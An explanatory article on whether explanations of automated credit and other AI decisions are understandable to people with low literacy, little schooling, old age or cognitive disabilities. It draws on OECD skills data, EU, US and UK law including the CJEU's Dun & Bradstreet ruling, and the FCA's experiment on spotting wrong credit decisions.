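# Do explanations of AI decisions work for people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities?

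## What is an AI explanation meant to do, and for whom?

An AI explanation is information about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system works. It is more than a disclosure, which is a notice that AI is in use and may not include any reasons. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, employers use them to filter CVs, and job agencies use them to predict who will find work. Even specialists can't follow the inner workings of many of these systems, so computer scientists have developed techniques for explaining them, a field called explainable AI. Lawmakers have also taken an interest, reasoning that people who know why a decision went against them can check the reasons and object.

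The reasoning assumes that the person can follow the explanation. Few researchers have tested this assumption with older people or with people who have low literacy, little schooling, or an intellectual or other cognitive disability.

### One refused loan, five explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. An automated system rejects her loan application. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000 before she reapplies.

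The table lists that explanation and four others the bank could have given her. The wording of each is invented, except for the counterfactual.

| Kind of explanation | What the bank might tell her | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature explanation | Your balance counted most against you. Your income counted in your favour. Your age made little difference. | How much would have to change |
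| Counterfactual explanation | With $14,000 in your account instead of $4,000, you would have got the loan. | Whether the bank had her other facts right |
| Criteria explanation | We lend to people who earn over $40,000 and have at least $14,000 in their account. | How the rule applies to her |
| List of the data used | Age 32, from your form. Income $50,000, from your form. Balance $4,000, from your bank. | Which of these facts mattered |
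| Confidence score | The system is 92% confident in its prediction about you. | Nearly everything |

Real versions are wordier. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) wrote several for an experiment with 8,860 UK adults, reported in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's financial regulator. Their data list gave every fact available to the algorithm, including facts it never used, with the source of each and the average for past applicants. Their feature explanation gave only the facts the algorithm used, how much each one counted, and in which direction. The longest version combined elements of both and added a decision rule of the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept", which is close to a criteria explanation.

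The counterfactual has received the most attention of any explanation for the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it, using the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been given it on £45,000. The system refuses the loan because the applicant's score is below a threshold. A counterfactual is a set of facts, as close as possible to the applicant's own, for which the score would reach that threshold. The bank can search for one by trying different inputs, without describing the inside of the model to anyone, and can state the result in a sentence.

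A short explanation can still mislead. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the applicant sensibly plans to raise her income to $55,000, save the extra $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34 with the $10,000 she was short. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning more. She may also assume that the bank would advise similar people in the same way. The counterfactual guarantees none of this, and with a complicated model any of these assumptions can be false. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card that explains which assumptions are safe. This is a reasonable fix, but their sample card for a loan applicant is four paragraphs long, while the original advice was two sentences, so the greater accuracy requires more reading.

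The best kind of explanation depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Wachter and colleagues listed three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds to contest it (object to it and have someone review it), and to learn what to change next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that contesting a decision and changing one's circumstances need different information, because contesting concerns a past decision that may be wrong, while changing one's circumstances concerns the next application. They treat justification, or whether anyone should be using the model at all, as a separate question and leave it mostly to experts.

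Suppose the bank had mistyped the applicant's income as $5,000. The plain list of data would reveal the error, but she might learn from a counterfactual only that she should save more. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data, and they point out that when someone contests a decision, the affected person has to find the mistake. A bank that sends its customers only counterfactuals gives them decent advice about saving but little help in finding its errors.

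### The applicant and the loan officer

The confidence score looks useless in the table because it suits a different user. A loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day can use it to decide which ones to check again.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 online participants to accept or reject eight loan requests each, some with no AI help and some with a prediction, a confidence score and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers measured how often participants decided correctly, how far they followed the AI and how much mental effort they used. When the system reported high confidence, participants followed it more and used less effort. This finding would be useful to an employer, but it doesn't show whether a refused applicant could tell that her refusal was a mistake.

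The professional user sees many cases, can get training, and loses little on any single one. The affected person usually sees one decision, often at a bad moment, and has nothing to compare it with. Her one advantage over a professional such as a loan officer is that she knows the facts of her own life. These differences matter for any test, because a study that gives participants the professional's role removes both the affected person's disadvantages and her advantage.

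Research has focused more on professionals than on the people affected by AI decisions. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, observe that explanations of AI systems rarely address what affected people need to know. They interviewed 24 people, recruited through a job agency in Austria and a block of flats where mostly retirees lived, about either a system that predicts employment or a health wristband for the care of older people. Participants could ask anything, and a researcher answered aloud. Participants became more confident, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else. The study was small and relied on what participants said about themselves, without scoring their understanding against correct answers. They were also deciding whether to adopt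 a system, rather than contesting a decision already made about them. The study still comes closer to the affected person's position than most.

### From explanation to remedy

An explanation can protect someone from a wrong decision only if they receive it, read it or have it read to them, understand it, and correctly judge that the decision is wrong. They must then complain or appeal, and somebody with the power to change the decision must put it right.

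In this example, a bank has wrongly refused 100 people. The rates below are invented, and each is a share of the people who got through the previous step.

| Step | Share who get through (invented) | People left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the explanation | 0.9 | 90 |
| Read or hear it | 0.7 | 63 |
| Understand it | 0.5 | about 32 |
| Judge that the decision is wrong | 0.5 | about 16 |
| Act | 0.3 | about 5 |

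Multiplying the rates gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.047, so about 5 people in 100 would act, even though none of the individual rates looks catastrophic. If half of their appeals succeeded, two or three people would get the loan they should have had.

Because the rates multiply, the share of people who act can never be higher than the lowest rate. Suppose the bank rewrites its letter so that everyone who reads it understands it. The number who act rises from about 5 to about 9. But if only 1 in 100 of those who spot the error then appeals, perhaps because the appeal form is online and the rest don't use the internet, the number who act drops to about 3 in 1,000. A rise at one step cannot make up for a near-zero rate at another. Likewise, an easier appeal form changes almost nothing for a group in which almost nobody understands the letter.

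Researchers on safety warnings have long divided communication into stages. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* follows a warning from its source through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and the warning can fail at any stage. The model was developed for workplace hazards, so it gives some support for viewing AI explanations this way but doesn't show how often they succeed or fail.

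People don't always take the steps in order. Someone may appeal because a refusal feels unfair, without having understood any of the reasons. A support person (a relative, carer, advocate or professional who goes through the information with them) may do the reading and much of the judging. The multiplication is best used to ask where a particular group drops out, and a study that measures only one step leaves the other rates unknown.

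### How well adults read and count

The best international figures on adult skills come from the *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The survey tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, the ability to use written text, and numeracy, the ability to use numbers. Both scales run from below Level 1 to Level 5.

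In the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, an average of 26% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy (17% at Level 1 and 9% below it), and 25% did so in numeracy. The share with low literacy ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of a 2026 report on the same survey, puts the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy at 31%, with 24% in England and 37% in the United States.

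In the OECD's description of literacy levels, a reader below Level 1 can tell whether a simple sentence makes sense. Most can read a short, easy paragraph, and they can find a single word or number in a very short text if the question asks for exactly that. At Level 1, a reader can manage a page of up to a few hundred words, provided the question points almost directly at the answer and the page contains little else to distract them. Weighing more than one criterion at a time first appears at Level 2.

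The OECD's levels describe texts and sums in general, so matching them to explanations of the refused loan takes some guesswork. A reader below Level 1 could probably find "$14,000" in a two-line letter, but probably not on the second page of a standard refusal, after the paragraphs on data protection. The criteria explanation in the table requires the reader to hold two conditions in mind, which looks like a Level 2 task. A feature explanation drawn as a stacked bar chart also looks like Level 2, since the OECD says adults at Level 2 in numeracy can interpret such charts. By this estimate, a quarter of adults would struggle with explanations that designers consider simple.

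The survey doesn't cover adults over 65. Some people could not take the test, often because of language, so the OECD estimated their scores from their background. These estimates have little effect on the total, since 27.8 of the 31 percentage points come from people who completed the test.

### Who the audiences are

Testing one simplified explanation on all these people as "vulnerable users" fails because their difficulties differ. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, 64% of low-skilled adults are weak in both literacy and numeracy, 20% in literacy alone and 16% in numeracy alone. Someone in the last group may read the bank's letter easily but struggle with the arithmetic.

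People with low literacy differ in how they read. The OECD timed low-skilled adults as they judged whether sentences made sense, and sorted the adults by speed and accuracy into four groups of roughly equal size. Some were quick and accurate. Some were accurate but slow, and a shorter letter and more time might be enough for them. Others were quick but careless, or perhaps guessing. The rest were slow and inaccurate, and may need a person to talk to.

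Having little schooling is not the same as having low literacy, although the two are linked. According to the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?*, 54% of adults who did not finish upper secondary school have low skills in literacy, numeracy or both, compared with 16% of graduates. A study that reports only its participants' education therefore doesn't show how well they read.

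Many people with poor scores were reading in a second language. Among those who could not complete the survey's opening interview because of a language barrier, 91% were born abroad and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school. An engineer who arrived last year, for example, may need only a translation. Simplifying the reasoning for her would be unnecessary and slightly insulting.

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems do and how they fail, and fluent, well-educated readers can lack it. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, showed 39 people the same slides explaining how a model told edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The participants were mushroom experts and students with varying levels of training in data analysis. They had problems with the explanations that were not due to poor basic reading. Students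 who were not mushroom specialists relied on the explanations alone to understand the model's output, and mostly found them insufficient. The experts checked the model against what they already knew. At times they skipped the slide and talked about mushrooms instead, in some cases because they could not understand the chart.

Older people are weaker readers on average, and 43% of those aged 55 to 65 have low literacy or numeracy, compared with 24% of those aged 16 to 25. But most people aged 55 to 65 do not, and old age brings difficulties that a literacy test doesn't measure, such as failing sight or hearing, or forgetting the start of a long message before reaching the end. Age is therefore a poor proxy for any one of these problems, and it doesn't establish whether someone has a disability.

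Intellectual disability means lifelong limits in reasoning and everyday skills that begin in childhood. People with an intellectual disability may have difficulty with the idea in an explanation as well as its words. Huang and Grote defend counterfactuals as intuitive because children begin to reason about how the past could have gone differently somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. Since this evidence is about children, researchers would have to test whether adults with an intellectual disability can use a counterfactual such as "if you had saved more, you would have got the loan", and the answer will vary from person to person. Easy Read, which pairs very short text with pictures, is mainly for this group.

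The wider term, cognitive disability, also includes dementia, brain injury, aphasia, dyslexia, autism and ADHD where they affect how someone uses information. A person with dyslexia may follow an explanation when they hear it but not when they read it. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can make a spoken explanation just as hard to follow as a written one, even for someone whose judgement about money has not changed. A person with dementia may understand the explanation but forget it before the appeal is due. A recording of the letter might be all the person with dyslexia needs, while the person with dementia would need someone to keep track of the deadline.

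## What does the law promise the person affected?

The fullest answer in European law comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The case arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month, and the judgment now guides how companies across the EU must explain automated decisions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

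A mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or renew a contract with a customer whom the court calls CK, because a specialist firm's automated credit assessment rated her too poor a risk for the monthly payment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

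Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic facts about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it considered the firm's obligation met, although the firm had told CK nothing new. CK challenged that refusal in court. The court that took her case noticed that the score the firm had sent her showed very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract.

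That court appointed an expert to work out what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. An auditor could use all of this, but most phone customers would probably not understand the formula.

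The Vienna court asked the CJEU for guidance, and on 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex its system, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

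The CJEU's reasoning starts from the right to contest an automated decision. The court held that people cannot get the full protection of that right unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. It supported this with earlier case law, official guidelines and a comparison of the GDPR's wording in several languages, but cited no evidence about what people understand when they receive an explanation.

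The CJEU also suggested that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. CK's data included her date of birth, address and sex, so an invented example might be "If you had lived in the next district, you would have got the contract." This is short and would give her a good reason to complain, but it wouldn't show whether the firm had her address right. The court treated checking the data as a separate right under the same article, so CK may need both an explanation and a copy of her data. User tests are needed to find out whether people with little schooling can use a counterfactual explanation.

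Under the ruling, a company can't withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, points out that the ruling leaves it unclear what a company must provide when even a model's developers don't fully understand how it reaches a decision. Any explanation of such a model may be only approximate.

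The right has limits that matter for people who struggle with paperwork. It covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The affected person also has to request the explanation, which adds a step before reading it. CK had a lawyer, a regulator that agreed with her and a final court ruling in her favour, but her case was still going more than five years after that ruling. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the CJEU did not decide the dispute, which the Vienna court still had to settle.

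### The average reader

Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to take "appropriate measures" to make the information they give people about their data concise, intelligible and easy to access, in clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". Children are the only group the article singles out. An explanatory passage at the front of the regulation adds that companies should use visual aids where appropriate.

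Under the 2018 transparency guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, information is "intelligible" if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. Read literally, a bank could meet this standard with a refusal letter that its average loan applicant can only just follow. If reading skills are spread evenly around the average, about half of its applicants would find that letter too hard. The quarter of adults at or below the OECD's Level 1 in literacy would be well within that half.

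What the standard requires depends on the audience. A charity that writes only to people with intellectual disabilities has to write for the average person among them, while a bank has to write for the average loan applicant. A man with an intellectual disability might therefore be able to read the charity's letter but not the bank's, even though both meet the standard. The bank is also more likely to use AI to make a decision about him.

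The guidelines soften this in two places. If a company knows that its users include people with disabilities or people who have difficulty getting information, it should take those difficulties into account. If it is unsure whether its text is intelligible, it can try the text on user panels or run readability tests. EU consumer law has a firmer rule for misleading and aggressive selling, with no equivalent in the GDPR. If a practice is likely to affect mainly an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age or infirmity, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies the viewpoint of an average member of that group.

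A refused applicant with low literacy could find some support in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The CJEU said Article 12 is meant to ensure that the data subject, the GDPR's term for the person whose data a company uses, "is able fully to understand the information". That seems to mean the applicant's own understanding rather than an average person's. The company would reply that Article 12 requires measures and does not guarantee results, and that it can't know how well each customer reads. This reply seems strong for a standard letter sent to thousands of people, but it is much weaker once an applicant has phoned to say that she can't follow the letter. The judgment doesn't settle the point, since nobody in the case suggested that CK had trouble reading.

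### The AI Act's three readers

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and public bodies use in credit, recruitment, education and public benefits (Annex III). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, such as a bank, which uses it. Three of its articles concern explanation or disclosure, but not all of them are meant to inform the affected person.

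| Article | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider informs the deployer | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | The deployer informs the affected person | A disclosure that a high-risk system is involved | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
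| 86 | The deployer informs the affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but no practical effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 13 requires information that deployers can understand, so the information is meant for the bank. Günther and colleagues think their explanation cards could help meet both Article 13 and Article 86, for both professionals and laypeople. The duty in Article 26(11) is separate from the labels that Article 50 requires on chatbots and AI-generated content, but both articles require only disclosure.

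Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to CK's right. According to *Article 86* on the EU's official AI Act Service Desk, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 can apply even when a human official made the final choice based on the AI output, while the GDPR right covers only decisions made by computer alone. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

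The dates changed in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The published text postpones the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 26, along with the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but it does not postpone Article 86. In slides circulated by the Council of the EU as *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission had told member states that Article 86 may already apply, but that nobody has to obey it while no system officially counts as high-risk. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had told readers to expect the right from 2 August 2026. Article 86 would not help someone who followed that advice today, though the GDPR might.

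Under the amended text, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore owe its customers nothing under Article 86.

The Act also leaves "clear and meaningful" undefined. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in CK's case should apply to the Act too. It also wants official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know they can ask. BEUC wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act as well, such as biased data or missing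 human oversight. Few consumers could spot either from a letter, whatever their reading level, and including the evidence would make the letter longer. A consumer organisation or support person might be able to use the evidence, which is a reason to put it in a separate document.

### American reasons and British safeguards

In the United States, lenders must give reasons to applicants they refuse, whether or not they used AI. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors they considered or scored. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, but Regulation B does not set a reading level.

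The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has applied this duty to AI in several circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if they don't fit the case. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). An online library run by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists no withdrawal of the 2023 circular. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), the bureau restated the duty for lenders that use machine learning in a new circular in May 2026. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance does not end it.

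Lenders don't have to explain much. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. This is a bare feature explanation. Many people with low literacy could read those three words, but they wouldn't learn from them what was wrong with their length of residence or how much longer would have been enough.

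Colorado's new law, which replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, does more to make decisions understandable to the people affected. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) reports that within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a company must describe the decision in plain language, explain the technology's role, and tell the consumer about their rights and how to request technical details. It also cites a law firm's reading that the disclosures must reach people with disabilities and people with limited English. The last group would include the newly arrived engineer who reads well in her own language.

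The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general must issue rules clarifying the disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Enforcement is less certain, because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that enforcement is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only once the state has finished its rules. Colorado's plain-language duty could therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it.

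The UK's version of the GDPR used to prohibit significant decisions made by computer alone, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows companies to make such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The company must give the person information about the decision, let them put their side, arrange for a human to step in if they ask, and let them contest the result. The older duties to use plain language and to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the decision remain. British courts may take the CJEU's ruling in CK's case into account but don't have to follow it.

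### What disability law adds

Disability law starts from the individual's difficulty, which the average-reader standard ignores. The broadest source is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU and the UK have ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 9 requires states to work towards equal access to information, including through help from other people. Article 21 covers accessible formats, and the convention's definition of communication includes plain language and people who read text aloud.

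Article 21 does not guarantee a refused loan applicant an accessible explanation. It requires states to provide accessible versions of information meant for the general public, but only to urge private companies to make their information accessible. A letter refusing someone a loan is not information for the general public, and it usually comes from a private company.

Article 12 of the convention concerns legal capacity, a person's power to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. States must recognise that people with disabilities have this capacity on an equal basis with others, and must give them access to the support they need to use it. A woman with an intellectual disability who takes her refusal letter to an advocate is using this kind of support, and the decision to appeal remains hers. None of the explanation rules in the GDPR or the AI Act requires a company to wait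 while she finds an advocate, or to explain the decision to the two of them together. The convention binds states, so she can't normally sue the bank under it.

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive whose rules have applied since June 2025, binds many businesses through national law. It covers consumer banking, including consumer credit, and requires information on these services to be no more complex than level B2 on the European scale for language learners. Laws rarely set a measurable limit on how hard a text may be. This limit is high, though, because a reader at B2 can follow the main ideas of a complex text on an abstract topic. That is well beyond what the OECD expects of adults at Level 1, although the two scales measure somewhat different things. The directive also doesn't mention letters that refuse credit, so a bank might argue that an individual refusal falls outside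 it.

Duties of reasonable adjustment focus more on the individual's needs. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to take reasonable steps when their usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Where the problem is information, those steps include providing it in an accessible format. Providers have to plan for this in advance. A man with aphasia could ask his bank to replace a long letter with a short call, pictures and a written note of the deadline, though he or someone close to him would probably have to tell the bank about his difficulty first. What counts as reasonable depends on cost and practicality. If the bank refused without good reason, he could take it to court.

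These duties do not protect everyone who can't follow an explanation. The Equality Act defines disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. Someone with dementia or severe dyslexia will often qualify. A man who reads badly because he left school at twelve has no impairment, so he has no right to an adjustment, even if he understands less of the letter than a customer with dyslexia. The same is true of an older person who is merely unfamiliar with AI. Both have to rely on the general standard, which is based on an average reader.

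### Proof of understanding

None of these rules requires a company to prove that the person who received an explanation understood it. They regulate the text and its format, or the steps the company took. The GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply, but a bank can do that by showing that it took appropriate measures. It can write a plain letter and record that it was sent without ever finding out whether customers understood it. The 2018 guidelines suggest user panels but do not require them. Britain's Consumer Duty goes further by expecting financial firms to test important communications where appropriate.

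The AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act has never covered the people affected by AI decisions, and lawmakers have recently weakened it even for companies' own staff. The Act originally told companies to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who operate their systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus reduced this to supporting the development of AI literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

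If a bank had to prove that each customer understood its explanation, it would have to quiz people it had just refused, which many would find insulting. A customer who failed the quiz might also end up worse off if the bank treated the result as a sign of incapacity. Regulators could instead require banks to test a standard letter on a sample of customers, which would avoid both problems provided that the sample includes people who read badly.

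Some explanation methods might not do well in such a test. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of AI explanation for a credit decision and asked whether they would satisfy the GDPR. They collected nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied. The sample was tiny, and the explanations were closer to the methods' raw output than to a letter a bank would send. But the participants were specialists in law and AI with no personal stake in the loan, so an affected person would probably find the same explanations harder to understand.

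## Do AI explanations help adults in general?

AI explanations help adults with some tasks and mislead them on others. In an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), people who learned more about how a credit algorithm worked felt more confident disagreeing with it but were worse at spotting its bad decisions. The researchers found this because they tested participants' judgement as well as asking their opinions.

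### Five ways to measure understanding

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the loan applicant with $4,000 in her account understood the bank's advice that $14,000 would have got her the loan. The easiest method is to ask her how well she understood it, often on a scale from 1 to 7, which measures her perceived understanding. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies and found that many used such scales to measure understanding, trust and satisfaction. The applicant's opinion matters, since she may throw away a letter she finds confusing. But she can't report a misunderstanding she hasn't noticed. She may well rate her understanding at 7 while wrongly assuming that the same advice will still hold in two years.

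A quiz has right answers, so her score is her measured understanding. If the researcher asks how much money she would have needed, she could answer correctly by copying the larger number from the letter, without knowing what it means for her. Guessing also inflates quiz scores. If a share *k* of participants know the answer and everyone else guesses among *m* options, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. With three options, a group in which only 30% know the answer will score about 53%.

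The researcher could instead describe another applicant and ask her what the system would decide. This tests whether she can apply the explanation to a new case, as she will have to when she reapplies. But most people would guess that a lender prefers customers with more money, so they might predict its decisions quite well without any explanation. She could also predict every decision correctly without ever wondering whether the decisions made sense.

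Asking her to spot a wrong decision comes closest to testing what she needs to contest one. The test has to include correct decisions too, because a participant who objects to everything will catch every error. She might also object to a wrong decision for the wrong reason. The researcher has to establish which decisions are wrong, which is easy when the bank has mistyped her income but much harder when its rule is merely questionable.

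Researchers can also test understanding by asking people to explain a decision in their own words. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave this task to 30 people after explaining an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. They looked for six signs of understanding taken from education research, such as applying the idea to a new situation or noticing one's own assumptions. Retelling can reveal misunderstandings that a quiz writer would not have anticipated, but it is slow, and the researcher has to judge every answer. Someone with aphasia might understand the decision but be unable to retell it, so some people with cognitive disabilities need a different test.

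Perceived understanding differs from measured understanding because readers can't easily see what a text leaves out. People tend to think they understand a topic in far more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." Reading a short, easy-to-read letter doesn't challenge that belief, but answering a quiz question might.

People can also be impressed by an explanation that means nothing to them. An earlier study, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), compared 96 American students on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots making identical moves to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. One robot gave reasons in plain English, one announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers that the researchers didn't explain to anyone.

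Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. The students rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers found the numbers hard to understand, but they showed no clear preference when ranking the three robots for intelligence. The study measured only impressions, and all the participants were 25 or younger. Still, the findings are a reason to worry about refusal letters with a line such as "The system is 92% confident in its prediction about you". That line could discourage an applicant from objecting, even though it gives her nothing she can check.

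### The FCA's five credit decisions

The FCA experiment combined three of these methods. Belton and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a paid research website, and randomly assigned them to four groups. All four groups judged the same five credit card applications. For each one, participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile of the applicant's true details, then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and then picked a reason from a list. The researchers paid them for each right answer, which gave them a motive to read carefully.

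One group got the list of available data, and another got the feature explanation. A third group got the feature explanation plus the sources and averages from the list. The last group got the same as the third, plus the decision rule.

Two of the five decisions, an acceptance and a refusal, were correct. The other three were refusals that the researchers had designed to be wrong:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt collection account from the past two years. The applicant's profile showed none.
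- **Too much weight on one fact.** The applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit. The algorithm refused them over a single debt collection account and considered nothing else.
- **A relevant fact ignored.** The applicant earned £280,000 but had one late payment and was using 80% of a small credit limit. The algorithm took no account of the income.

The table shows the results for the group with the list of data and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. Differences of one point or less could be due to chance, while larger differences are statistically significant.

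| | List of data | Feature explanation | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged correctly** | | | | |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **Answered correctly in the quiz** | | | | |
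| What the algorithm's role was | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Which fact mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| **Opinions** | | | | |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Would feel confident disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone recognised the correct decisions, whichever explanation they had. The explanations made a difference only when the lender had made a mistake, and the direction of the difference depended on the kind of mistake.

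#### Wrong data and faulty logic

To catch the wrong data, participants had to notice that the lender listed one debt collection account while their profile showed none. This figure was one of six rows in the list of data but the only row in the feature explanation. Belton and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to spot when there is less to read, and cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that extra information made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes.

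The two-point difference widens once participants have to give a reason. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among people who correctly challenged a decision, 69% of those shown the list of data chose the error in the data as their reason, compared with 80% of those shown the feature explanation. Multiplying these rates by the share who challenged the decision gives about 64% of the list group and 75% of the feature group who both challenged it and chose the right reason. The reason would matter in practice because the lender promised to reconsider only if the customer gave a valid one.

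When the algorithm's logic was at fault, the list worked better. It didn't show how the algorithm weighed the facts, so participants had to use their own judgement about whether someone earning £180,000 should get a credit card. Belton and colleagues think the other groups checked whether the lender had followed the algorithm's logic instead of asking whether that logic was sensible.

The decision rule provides the best evidence for this. For the £180,000 earner, the rule was to reject anyone whose number of debt collection accounts was "greater than 0.5". The applicant had one, so the lender had followed its rule. The last two groups received the same explanation, except that one group also saw the rule, which added no facts about the applicant. Of those who didn't see the rule, 71% challenged this refusal, compared with 59% of those who did. For the applicant whose income the algorithm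 ignored, the shares were 36% and 31%.

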